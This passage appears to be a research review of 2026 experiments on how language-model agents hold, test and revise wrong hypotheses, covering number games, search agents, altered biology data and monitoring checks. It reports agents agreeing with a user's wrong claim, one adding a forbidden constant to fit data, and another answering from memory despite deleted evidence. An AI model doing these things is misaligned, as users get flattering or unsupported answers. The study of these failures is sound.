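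Because the model states a guess before each test, the researchers could classify every test as compatible, if the triple fits the guess, or incompatible, if it doesn't. A ratio of 0.5 incompatible tests to each compatible one means a third of the tests were incompatible. In the table, the correction rate c is calculated from the two columns before it. The last two columns give success with two prompts meant to improve the choice of tests.

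| Model | First guess right | Right at some point | c | Incompatible : compatible | Success, "opposites" prompt | Success, two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 6% | 5% | 0.35 | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 23% | 6% | 0.72 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 33% | 13% | 0.50 | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 21% | 17% | 0.37 | 38% | 20% |
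| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| **With thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 21% | 14% | 0.15 | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 34% | 24% | 0.19 | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 41% | 31% | 0.14 | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8% | 35% | 30% | 0.32 | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 11% | 50% | 44% | 0.36 | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 73% | 70% | 0.66 | 78% | 78% |

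Success ranged from 6% to 78% across models and prompts. Most first guesses were wrong, so the game mainly tests whether a model can correct itself. GPT-4o corrected none of its 71 wrong first guesses, despite having up to 45 turns for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 70% of its wrong first guesses. These figures are generous because a game counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden rule, even if the model dropped that rule on the next turn. An agent doing real work has to recognise the right answer and stop.

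All eleven models ran more compatible than incompatible tests. Across models and prompts, a higher ratio of incompatible to compatible tests tended to go with more success, which Jhaveri and colleagues take as evidence that confirmation bias holds models back. But a stronger model may choose better tests and also make better use of the answers, so the correlation alone does not show that the choice of tests caused the success.

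The effect of thinking also complicates their account. Turning it on raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models by 9 to 15 percentage points, but their ratios fell, with incompatible tests dropping from 42% to 16% of Qwen3-14B's total. Thinking must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the models infer better rules from the answers they had.

### When a confirming test can refute

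The ratio is a measure of poor testing only if compatible tests are the wrong ones to run. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that they often are not. They call a test of a case that should fit the hypothesis a positive test. Whether it can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth:

- If the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's game, positive tests never refute it.
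- If the guess is too broad, only positive tests can. When the true rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is "rising by two", the set 1-3-5 fits the guess and gets a no.
- If the two merely overlap, either kind of test can refute the guess.

A player doesn't know which case applies, but can estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose there are 1,000 possible triples, the true rule covers 100 of them, and the guess covers 100, 60 of which fit the rule. A random positive test refutes the guess 40% of the time. The other 40 triples that fit the rule are among the 900 the guess excludes, so a random incompatible test refutes it only 4.4% of the time. In general, when the guess and the rule each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute a wrong guess as an incompatible one. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people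 investigate, such as diseases, are uncommon, so positive tests are often the better choice. Positive tests fail in Wason's game because every triple that fits the usual guesses also fits the much broader rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd", which covers seven triples in eight, but "all prime", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1" each cover well under 1%. If a model starts from 79-43-31 and guesses "all positive" when the hidden rule is "all prime", the compatible test 8-6-4 refutes the guess, and no incompatible test could. If the model guesses "all prime" and the rule is "contains a prime", only an incompatible test can refute the guess, a difference the ratio doesn't capture.

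With the plain prompt, all six thinking models did best on rules about number properties, the category that includes these three narrow rules. Klayman and Ha's argument predicts this result for models that mostly run compatible tests, but the models may also have done well because it is easy to spot that three numbers are all prime or all end in 1.

### Prompts that change the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. The "Think-in-Opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of an earlier example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The "Dual-Goal" prompt calls triples that fit the hidden rule DAX and all others MED, and asks the model to find a rule for each. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which similar labels greatly improved people's success at Wason's game. People treated the labels as two hypotheses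 and tried examples of both, so a triple chosen to confirm the MED rule could also refute the DAX rule.

The paper's main result is that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average across both prompts for the six models run with thinking. Across all eleven models, success rose from 32% to 39%. The opposites prompt raised average success by 12 points with thinking and 6 points without it. The two-rule prompt raised it by 15 points with thinking but lowered it from 19% to 13% without it.

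Most of that loss came from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. With the two-rule prompt and no thinking, Qwen3-32B succeeded only in games where its first guess was right, so testing never led it from a wrong first guess to the correct rule. Its replies averaged about 15 tokens, which left no room to work out the two rules before stating them. That may be why the two-rule prompt harmed this model but helped models that had room to reason.

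The prompts raised the ratio in 18 of 22 cases, but better tests may not explain all of the gain in success. With the opposites prompt, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Several other models wrote more reasoning per turn with the new prompts, which could also have helped.

In a smaller but more direct experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them each was equally likely, and allowed four tests. The opposites prompt doubled the ratio for the 14B and 32B models, to about 2. Yet the success rate stayed at 79% for the 14B model and rose only from 77% to 79% for the 32B model. The 8B model improved more, from 69% to 78%. The researchers think the task was too simple for the choice of tests to matter much. Another possibility is that incompatible tests help most when the model still has to think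 of the right rule, because an unexpected yes can suggest it.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be included with every task, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the habit permanent through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. They recorded the reasoning and tests that a "teacher" model produced with the opposites prompt, then trained a "student" model to produce the same output with the plain prompt. The 72,000 training examples included games that the teacher lost, and their hidden rules differed from those in the final evaluation.

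Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own output, slightly above its score with the opposites prompt. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% after training on its own output, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and reached 59% with the larger model as teacher. Part of the gain to 59% came from copying a stronger model, since Qwen3-8B reached 44% even when the teacher used the plain prompt, with no significant change in the ratio.

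To test whether the habit carried over to other tasks, the researchers used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. A machine turns on when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. The player must identify the blickets and the rule for turning on the machine, such as whether it needs all of them or just one. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77% after it was trained only on the number game. The opposites prompt, adapted to this task, raised the untrained model's success rate to 86%. Training Qwen3-8B on its own output had no clear effect (32% to 34%).

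In mathematics, the smaller model gained more. The models attempted competition problems and had up to five retries after learning that an answer was wrong. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B had a final score of 60% with the training and 33% without it, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On a harder set, BeyondAIME, the scores were 40% and 30%. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small and not significant, perhaps because it had fewer errors left to correct. These scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so they do not measure correction alone. The models also do not choose tests in this task, so any benefit must come from something broader than better tests, such as a greater readiness to leave a failed approach.

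### Checking without calculating

Choosing a good test helps little if the agent does not compare the result with its hypothesis. Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, studied both steps by testing seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 174 hidden equations such as A + B/C. The agent set the values of three to five variables, saw the result, and tried to work out the equation.

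Almost any choice of values is informative here, because the answer is a number and not just a yes or no. Suppose the agent guesses (A + B)/C when the true formula is A + B/C. With A = 4, B = 6 and C = 2, the guess gives 5 but the agent sees 7, so it only has to compare the two to find the error. Setting every variable to 1 would not reveal the error, because both formulas give 2.

The agents often skipped this calculation. The researchers read a sample of runs by three of the models. Without worked examples in the prompt, about half of the agents' recorded thoughts included a check of a hypothesis, but only 26% to 39% of those checks contained an explicit calculation. With three worked examples, that share fell to 10% to 18%. Some of the other checks may have been real, since an agent can check a very simple equation without writing out the sum. Calculation errors appeared in at most about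 3% of all steps, so wrong arithmetic was not the main problem.

Without examples or guidance, the models found only 0.6% to 16.1% of the equations. When Qwen2.5-32B proposed more than one hypothesis in a run, it often repeated an earlier one (44% on average). Agents also patched failing equations. One changed A×B + C×D to A×B + C×D − 11, although the instructions allowed only variables and operators. Knežević and colleagues suggest this may reflect confirmation bias, because the agent adjusts its hypothesis to fit new data when it should reconsider the whole equation.

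Without worked examples, an external verdict on each hypothesis raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate only from 6.3% to 8.6%. The average number of hypotheses per run rose from about 3 to 14, so the model was rejecting more guesses but seldom finding better ones.

Choosing better tests for the agents did not solve the problem either. On their own, the three closely studied models changed one variable at a time in only 22% of their tests. In a separate condition, the researchers chose the values and always changed one variable at a time. Without worked examples, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 4.6% to 10.3%, left Llama-3.3-70B's at 14.9%, and lowered GPT-4o's from 21.8% to 16.7%. Fuller guidance, which also prompted the agent to reason about each change and gave it verdicts on its hypotheses, raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 12.6% to 24.7%.

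### From toy rules to real tools

These experiments show that a model can keep a wrong hypothesis through dozens of turns of error-free feedback, and that a short instruction can change which tests it runs. They are less useful for estimating how often agents make this mistake in real tasks. The games are designed to make first guesses unreliable, because each starting triple fits many rules. Tests in real tasks also vary in cost and risk, and their results may be wrong. None of the models tested is current, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the others suggests newer models may do considerably better. Jhaveri and colleagues leave tool use and debugging to future work.

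Toy rules also remove knowledge that an agent would normally use. Knežević and colleagues gave their models 26 equations from science, first with abstract letters and then with meaningful abbreviations and the variables' full names. Llama-3.3-70B found 38.5% of the equations with abstract letters and all 26 with meaningful names, presumably because it recognised the formulas. Similarly, an experienced agent may already know which test separates two common database faults. The agents in that study also could not use external tools. An agent with a code interpreter could check an equation against every observation with a short program, if it chose to run one.

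Counting compatible and incompatible tests does not work well for this kind of work. In the shop example, running the slow query on an idle copy and reading more of the slow-query log are both positive tests of the index hypothesis, but only the first can refute it. A scaffold that requires the agent to look for contrary evidence should therefore have it work out what each rival explanation predicts, rather than count the tests that are incompatible with its current guess.

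## Experiments that plant a wrong hypothesis or change the evidence

In the number game, a model makes its own first guess, so a model that fails may have started further from the truth than one that succeeds. Researchers can remove that difference by planting a wrong answer or by changing the evidence for an answer the agent already holds. They then run the same model on the same question without the change and compare the results to measure how much the change hurt its performance.

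### A wrong suggestion in a small search world

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 collections of documents, which they call worlds, and tested ten models on them in three experiments. Each world holds 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so a model cannot answer from memory. Most documents are 17 or 18 words long. The agent has two tools. One searches by keyword and returns up to three titles with short previews, and the other opens one document in full.

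In one experiment, an agent has eight tool calls to find out who wrote a certain work. Three documents from the time of the work name the right author, and three later ones name somebody else. In one set of runs, the agent gets only the question. In another, the user adds that they believe the person named in the later documents is the author, but are not sure and would like the agent to check.

The agent can fail to correct this suggestion at three points. Its searches may never return counter-evidence (a document that names the right author), it may see such a document in the results but not open it, or it may open the document and still give the wrong name. Each pair of percentages in the table is for runs without the suggestion, then runs with it.

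| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
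| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models failed at the search. With the wrong name suggested, Sol retrieved counter-evidence 41 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by almost the same amount. In the 66 runs where it opened a document naming the right author, it never gave the suggested name. The problem was how it worded its searches. The wrong name appeared in 15% of its queries without the suggestion and in 68% with it. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so a query containing the wrong name tends to return documents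 about the wrong person. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether Sol was looking for support for the suggested name or just copying it from the request. The loss might be smaller with a search engine that matches on meaning.

Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but opened it less than half as often as it did without the suggestion. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy mainly after opening the counter-evidence. MiniMax retrieved it as often as without the suggestion and opened it only slightly less often, but still gave the wrong name in 45% of the runs where it had opened a document contradicting that name.

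The wrong suggestion did not measurably harm Claude Opus 5 in this setting; its accuracy was two points higher with the suggestion than without it (95% interval from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.8). Xiao and Yu left the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of the comparison because it returned too many empty responses.

The suggestion came from a user, so some of the loss may reflect deference to the user, and an agent might treat its own hypothesis differently. In further runs, the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points compared with no hypothesis, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was large enough to detect. This test is weak, though, because a model has no basis for guessing the author of an invented work and so has little reason to hold on to its guess.

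### Why opening more counter-evidence did not always help

Xiao and Yu then tried to undo the harm from the wrong suggestion by adding one sentence to the instructions. They tested two versions, telling the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the same wrong suggestion and no added sentence.

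| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

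With the first instruction, Sol recovered nearly all of the 42 points. With the second, it recovered about half, perhaps because an agent that has never come across the right candidate can read only one side. Both results are consistent with Sol's only problem being finding the evidence.

GLM-5 gained 30 points although it hardly opened any more counter-evidence. It had already been opening these documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more and became less accurate. Its main weakness was in weighing documents that disagree, which opening more of them does not fix. Xiao and Yu do not explain the drop, but possibly the extra reading also gave MiniMax more text supporting the wrong name. They call these trials exploratory and did not compare the instruction with an unrelated extra sentence. Still, an evaluation that counted only how often agents consult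 contrary sources would have wrongly recorded an improvement for MiniMax and no effect for GLM-5.

### Result order and dead ends

The other two experiments changed what the agent encountered during the task. In one, the first page of results always contained the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one irrelevant. Putting the wrong one first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 (GLM-5) to 66 (MiniMax M2.5) percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, which the planted suggestion had not harmed, the share rose by 26 points. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but gave it in 43% of the others.

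This experiment allowed only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. An agent that opens one document for each answer may then have no good reason to prefer either. In the example Xiao and Yu print, the wrong name comes from a symposium's bulletin and the right one from recollections of the symposium, and many readers would trust the bulletin. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that the sources conflict, which seems a fair answer, though it did not count as correct. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs, which is why result order seemed to affect it so little. The experiment shows that result order matters when an agent has to stop early, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with time to look further.

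When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt at once, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. That condition also supplied full texts, which the models did not have to open, so it does not isolate the effect of searching.

The third experiment tested whether earlier work on a dead end keeps an agent on it. The agent's trace began with ten invented steps on a search path that could not lead to the answer, and the agent then had 12 more calls. It counted as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route. Comparison runs began with ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents, to separate the effect of the dead end from that of a long trace.

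Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every run with no earlier steps, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Of the eight other models tested, MiniMax was unaffected. The rest changed strategy 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps, but each still did so in over 82% of runs. Telling the agent that somebody else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference, so the models do not seem to have kept the earlier strategy because the work was their own.

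### A model's own wrong answers in a larger collection

Real documents are longer than 18 words, and most agents can make more than eight calls. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) came closer to those conditions with BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that each require several facts from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The researchers had four open-weight models answer every question from memory, then put each model's own wrong answers back into the conversation as something the assistant had already said.

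The models first received passages containing the right answer and did no searching. When the earlier turn flatly stated the wrong answer, Gemma-4-31B still gave the right one 95.4% of the time, Qwen3.5-35B 93.7% and gpt-oss-120b 92.9%. These figures are correction rates, because every question began with a wrong answer. Nemotron-3-Nano was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% when the earlier answer was absent.

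Pressure from the user lowered accuracy more. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% and that of gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. When Nemotron failed, it mostly agreed with the user. Of the correct answers that gpt-oss lost, 34 became refusals to answer and 19 became agreement with the user.

Pagadala and colleagues then let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for up to 20 rounds. The planted answer, now worded as an unsure guess, raised the share of runs ending in that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The agent had retrieved the page with the right answer in eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended this way, and had opened it in three. It had not retrieved the page in any of the 21 Nemotron runs. The planted answer did little harm to overall accuracy, which fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5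 and rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, because most runs on questions this hard fail with or without it.

On a smaller set of about 25 questions, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a source that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. So agents also fail to open the right document outside tiny artificial collections. Inserting the decisive passage into the agent's text raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with inserting a neutral passage. Nemotron also failed in a way that Xiao and Yu's three places do not cover. In 19 of 51 runs that began with the decisive passage in its text, it kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds and gave no answer.

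### Removing or reversing the data behind an answer

Researchers can also edit the evidence and leave the agent's expectations alone. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, in which an agent analyses a file recording how active each gene is in each cell. They prepared three altered versions of every file. The first shuffled the rows and names but left the evidence intact. The second removed the evidence for the right answer, and the third reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed the effect of each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

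The answer to one question is PECAM1, the gene that marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. After the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the file, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

Averaged over Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, the agents scored 95% on the original data. With the evidence removed, they still earned 77% of the available credit. They said the data could not settle the question in 35% of the runs without evidence, but still gave the original answer in 84% of the runs where they said this. When the data was changed to support another option, they chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Only 41% of runs passed all three tests, which required the right answer on the original data, a changed answer or a warning when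 the evidence was removed, and the new answer when the evidence was reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gave similar results.

The 77% overstates how strongly the agents resisted changes to the evidence. They answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data at all, and the format forced them to pick an option, so the original answer was usually still the best guess. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57% of the runs with evidence removed and never on intact data, and credit for the original answer fell to 31%. The wording of some questions also favours answering from memory. The endothelial question asks which gene "was used to identify" the cells, and editing a file does not change which gene the original scientists used.

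Reversed data are a harder test, but even there an agent can have good reason to keep its answer. In one case the researchers moved the activity of the gene RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. RHO carries the instructions for the light-sensitive protein of rods, and Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that somebody had mislabelled the column. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that RHO is most active in rods, that a mislabelled file would show the reverse 1% of the time, and that if the textbooks were wrong the file would show the reverse 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule the agent should still be

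(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.91

sure of the textbook answer. If it had started only 90% sure, it should end below 9%. Keeping an answer against the data is reasonable when well-established knowledge supports it, and rarely so for a first guess about why a web shop is slow.

Most of the agents did not seem to be reasoning this way. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents accepted reversals that a biologist would find unremarkable, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Another experiment replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy on the original data barely changed, from 94% to 91%, but the agents now followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. This shows that the agents could do the analysis, but familiar gene names had led them to disregard its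 result.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of trusting a wrong tool result over a correct memory. In Yang and colleagues' study of altered tool results, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching. After the researchers altered the search results, several models changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey.

### Recognising weaker support without revising, and the reverse

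Logic puzzles with made-up words remove both prior knowledge and doubts about the source. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations to test defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception turns up. A rule might be that things of one invented kind normally have a certain property, and a later message might add that a particular one is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion still holds (yes, no or unknown). In the part of the benchmark built on such default rules, it then says whether the fact strengthened, weakened or did not affect the conclusion.

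GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the facts that defeated its earlier conclusion, but gave the right revised answer for only 20.3% of them. The figures were 85.1% and 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5.1 revised correctly 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its current answer than on facts that defeated it, but the gap shrank to one point when the model reasoned at length before replying.

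The models gave their yes-or-no answer before the label, so they may not have recognised the weakening when they answered. This makes it doubtful that they knew better and would not change their minds. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label first, Gemma-4-31B's label accuracy fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3% to 41.4%. In everyday language, a fact can also weaken a conclusion without overturning it, but the benchmark's formal rules don't allow that reading. GPT-5-mini showed almost no gap on a second type of puzzle, about properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, so it was able to revise in some settings.

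Other models drop conclusions they should keep. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a simple choice. The rule is to pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is right. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still right because B has the highest score.

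All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 46.7% of the time on average when the answer should stay the same and 93.1% when it should change. Some appear to have treated B's loss of priority as ruling B out. Writing out a short line of reasoning raised accuracy to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same and left it almost unchanged when the answer should change. Across this task and three others, telling models to review the remaining evidence made them better at keeping a right answer by only 3.2 points.

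As with trust in tools, a general instruction to be more willing to change would make models keep fewer answers that should change but abandon more that should stay. Training on examples did better, since it can teach a model to tell these cases apart. After Park and colleagues trained five of the models on the candidate task, accuracy rose by an average of 44.5 points where the answer should stay and by 9.2 points where it should change. Most of this skill did not transfer to the three other sets of problems, where the same training improved how often models kept right answers by only 2 to 6 points. All the models in this study were fairly small, and none used a tool.

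### Agreement between repeated runs

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer. Somebody running an agent on a real problem does not, and would like a warning that it has settled too early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for one inside the model. At each step a language model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it computes the next word. They ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the same step. For n runs with hidden states h₁ to hₙ, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs,

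S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over i < j,

where the cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high value at step 4 means that the runs have reached nearly the same internal state well before most of them finish.

When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, their lengths tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this was because the runs had read the same pages. Overlap in retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing detectable. On the harder half of the questions, hidden-state similarity was unrelated to variation in length even before controlling for overlap.

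Similarity also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. On 21 questions, the agent was right in at most a fifth of its runs and gave the same wrong answer in at least three fifths. Average similarity was 0.932 on these questions and 0.903 on the 62 it usually got right, a difference that chance could easily explain. Repeated runs can share a mistake, just as a model can repeat its own mistake when it reviews its answer, and these runs also shared a search engine. Ten copies of the shop's agent that began with the slow-query log would have very similar hidden states and would all blame the missing index.

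The researchers also told the agent to commit to one strategy after its third step. Its hidden states became more alike (0.995, compared with 0.922 for the standard agent), but accuracy was no better (90.8%, compared with 92.3%). A monitor based on three unfinished runs predicted fairly well which questions would produce varied behaviour. It could help decide which questions to give extra runs, but it would miss those the agent consistently gets wrong.

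Mehta and Datta acknowledge that the measure also cannot show that an agent settled too early. Early agreement is harmless if the answer is right, and sensible if the evidence was already conclusive. To show that an agent accepted an answer prematurely, an experimenter has to put refuting evidence within its reach and check whether the agent finds it, opens it and changes its answer.

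## Experiments on when agents replan and whether it helps

An agent that finds refuting evidence and changes its answer still has to change what it does next. Whether replanning helps depends on whether the agent notices that it needs a new plan, has learned anything new to base it on, and comes up with one that is better than continuing with the old plan. A final success rate combines these factors, but several experiments from 2026 help separate them.

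### Retrying, repairing and abandoning the hypothesis

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* includes a run in which an agent has to find the deals for Great Escape, a park on the Six Flags website. The agent plans to open the deals page, select the park from a menu and read the offers. The selection fails, and the agent opens the menu and tries the same option twice more, with the same result. This is retrying, which changes neither the plan nor the hypothesis behind it. A local repair would replace only the failed step, for example by searching for the park by name. To abandon the hypothesis, the agent would have to stop assuming that it can reach the deals through that menu. The human plan for this task goes to the park's own page and then to its ticket shop.

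In the slow web shop example, building the index at a quieter hour would be a local repair. Like retrying the index command, it could succeed and leave the shop as slow as before, because it is still based on the missing index being the cause. Coding agents face the same problem when they repair the wrong cause.

How much of a plan is worth keeping depends on how much of it rests on whatever broke. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works this out mathematically. Let d be the share of the remaining actions that either cannot go ahead or depend on one that cannot. Repair is better than replanning when

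C_new − C_rep(d) + σ[D_new − D_rep(d)] > Q(d).

C_new and C_rep(d) are the costs of writing a new plan and of repairing the old one, and Q(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. D_new and D_rep(d) measure how far each option departs from the old plan, and σ is the cost per unit of change to people or other agents who rely on it. As d grows, repair costs more, changes more and gives a worse result. Beyond some threshold the agent should therefore replan, unless σ is so high that repair always wins. (Tewari uses "abandon" for giving up the goal itself, for example by handing the task to a person.)

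A plan reaches the threshold sooner when each step depends on the one before. If 12 steps form a single chain, one broken step puts 6.5 steps in doubt on average, compared with two if they form four separate chains of three. In the shop plan, refuting the missing-index hypothesis puts the whole plan in doubt (d = 1), so the only reason to keep any of it would be that other people have already arranged their work around the index.

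In its basic form, Tewari's model assumes that replanning produces the best plan available. Language models do not always manage that.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured whether agents notice a problem separately from whether they can repair it. They had agents write programs that would later run with no model watching, along with checks to raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true. In one test, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 16 programs that each compiled a daily report from data in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. The researchers then made 12 different changes to how the apps answered requests.

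Seven of the changes broke every program, causing 112 failures. The programs' own checks missed 95% of these failures. But when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired all 112.

To measure the effect of not raising an alarm, they used the recorded results to replay ten-day deployments in which the apps changed just before day 4. The first alarm opened a single repair session at the end of that day, and the repaired program took over the next day. A deployment's value is the number of days with a fully correct report, divided by the number the original program would have achieved if nothing had changed. Without a repair, a program produces correct reports on the three days before the change and on very few days afterwards. If the alarm comes on the day of the change, the deployment loses only day 4, so its value is about 0.90.

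| What calls the agent back | Standard instructions | Purpose of the checks explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The program's own checks | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| A general monitor | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The general monitor is a separate program that learns the usual range of many statistics from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when the statistics fall outside that range.

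The second column comes from 16 new programs, for which Codex's instructions contained one extra paragraph. The standard instructions already said that the program would run unsupervised and that a failed check would raise an alarm. The extra paragraph warned that the apps might change without notice and that only an alarm could bring the agent back. It did not describe any of the changes used in the test.

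Codex then wrote checks that compared independent ways of getting the same information, such as asking an app for a filtered list and filtering the full list itself. These checks missed none of 122 failures. But the failures came from only eight kinds of change, so the 95% interval for the miss rate extends to 37%. The new programs were about three times as long, and their reports were right on 96% of normal days, down from 100%. The same paragraph helped three open-weight models little or not at all, and their checks still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

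A correct check can also miss a failure when the event it tests never happens. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one of Codex's programs checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero without an alarm. When the instructions explained the purpose of the checks, every program also checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6%. In the shop, a check that the new index exists would pass while customers still waited four seconds, so the agent also needs to check the response time.

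A better monitor helps little if the agent seldom succeeds at the repair. On a task of adjusting an online service's capacity, replacing the checks in Codex's programs with the general monitor raised the value from 0.56 to 0.83. Keeping those checks but making every repair perfect would have added only 0.03. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B seldom succeeded at the repair, and the general monitor raised their values only from 0.38 to 0.46 and 0.47, respectively.

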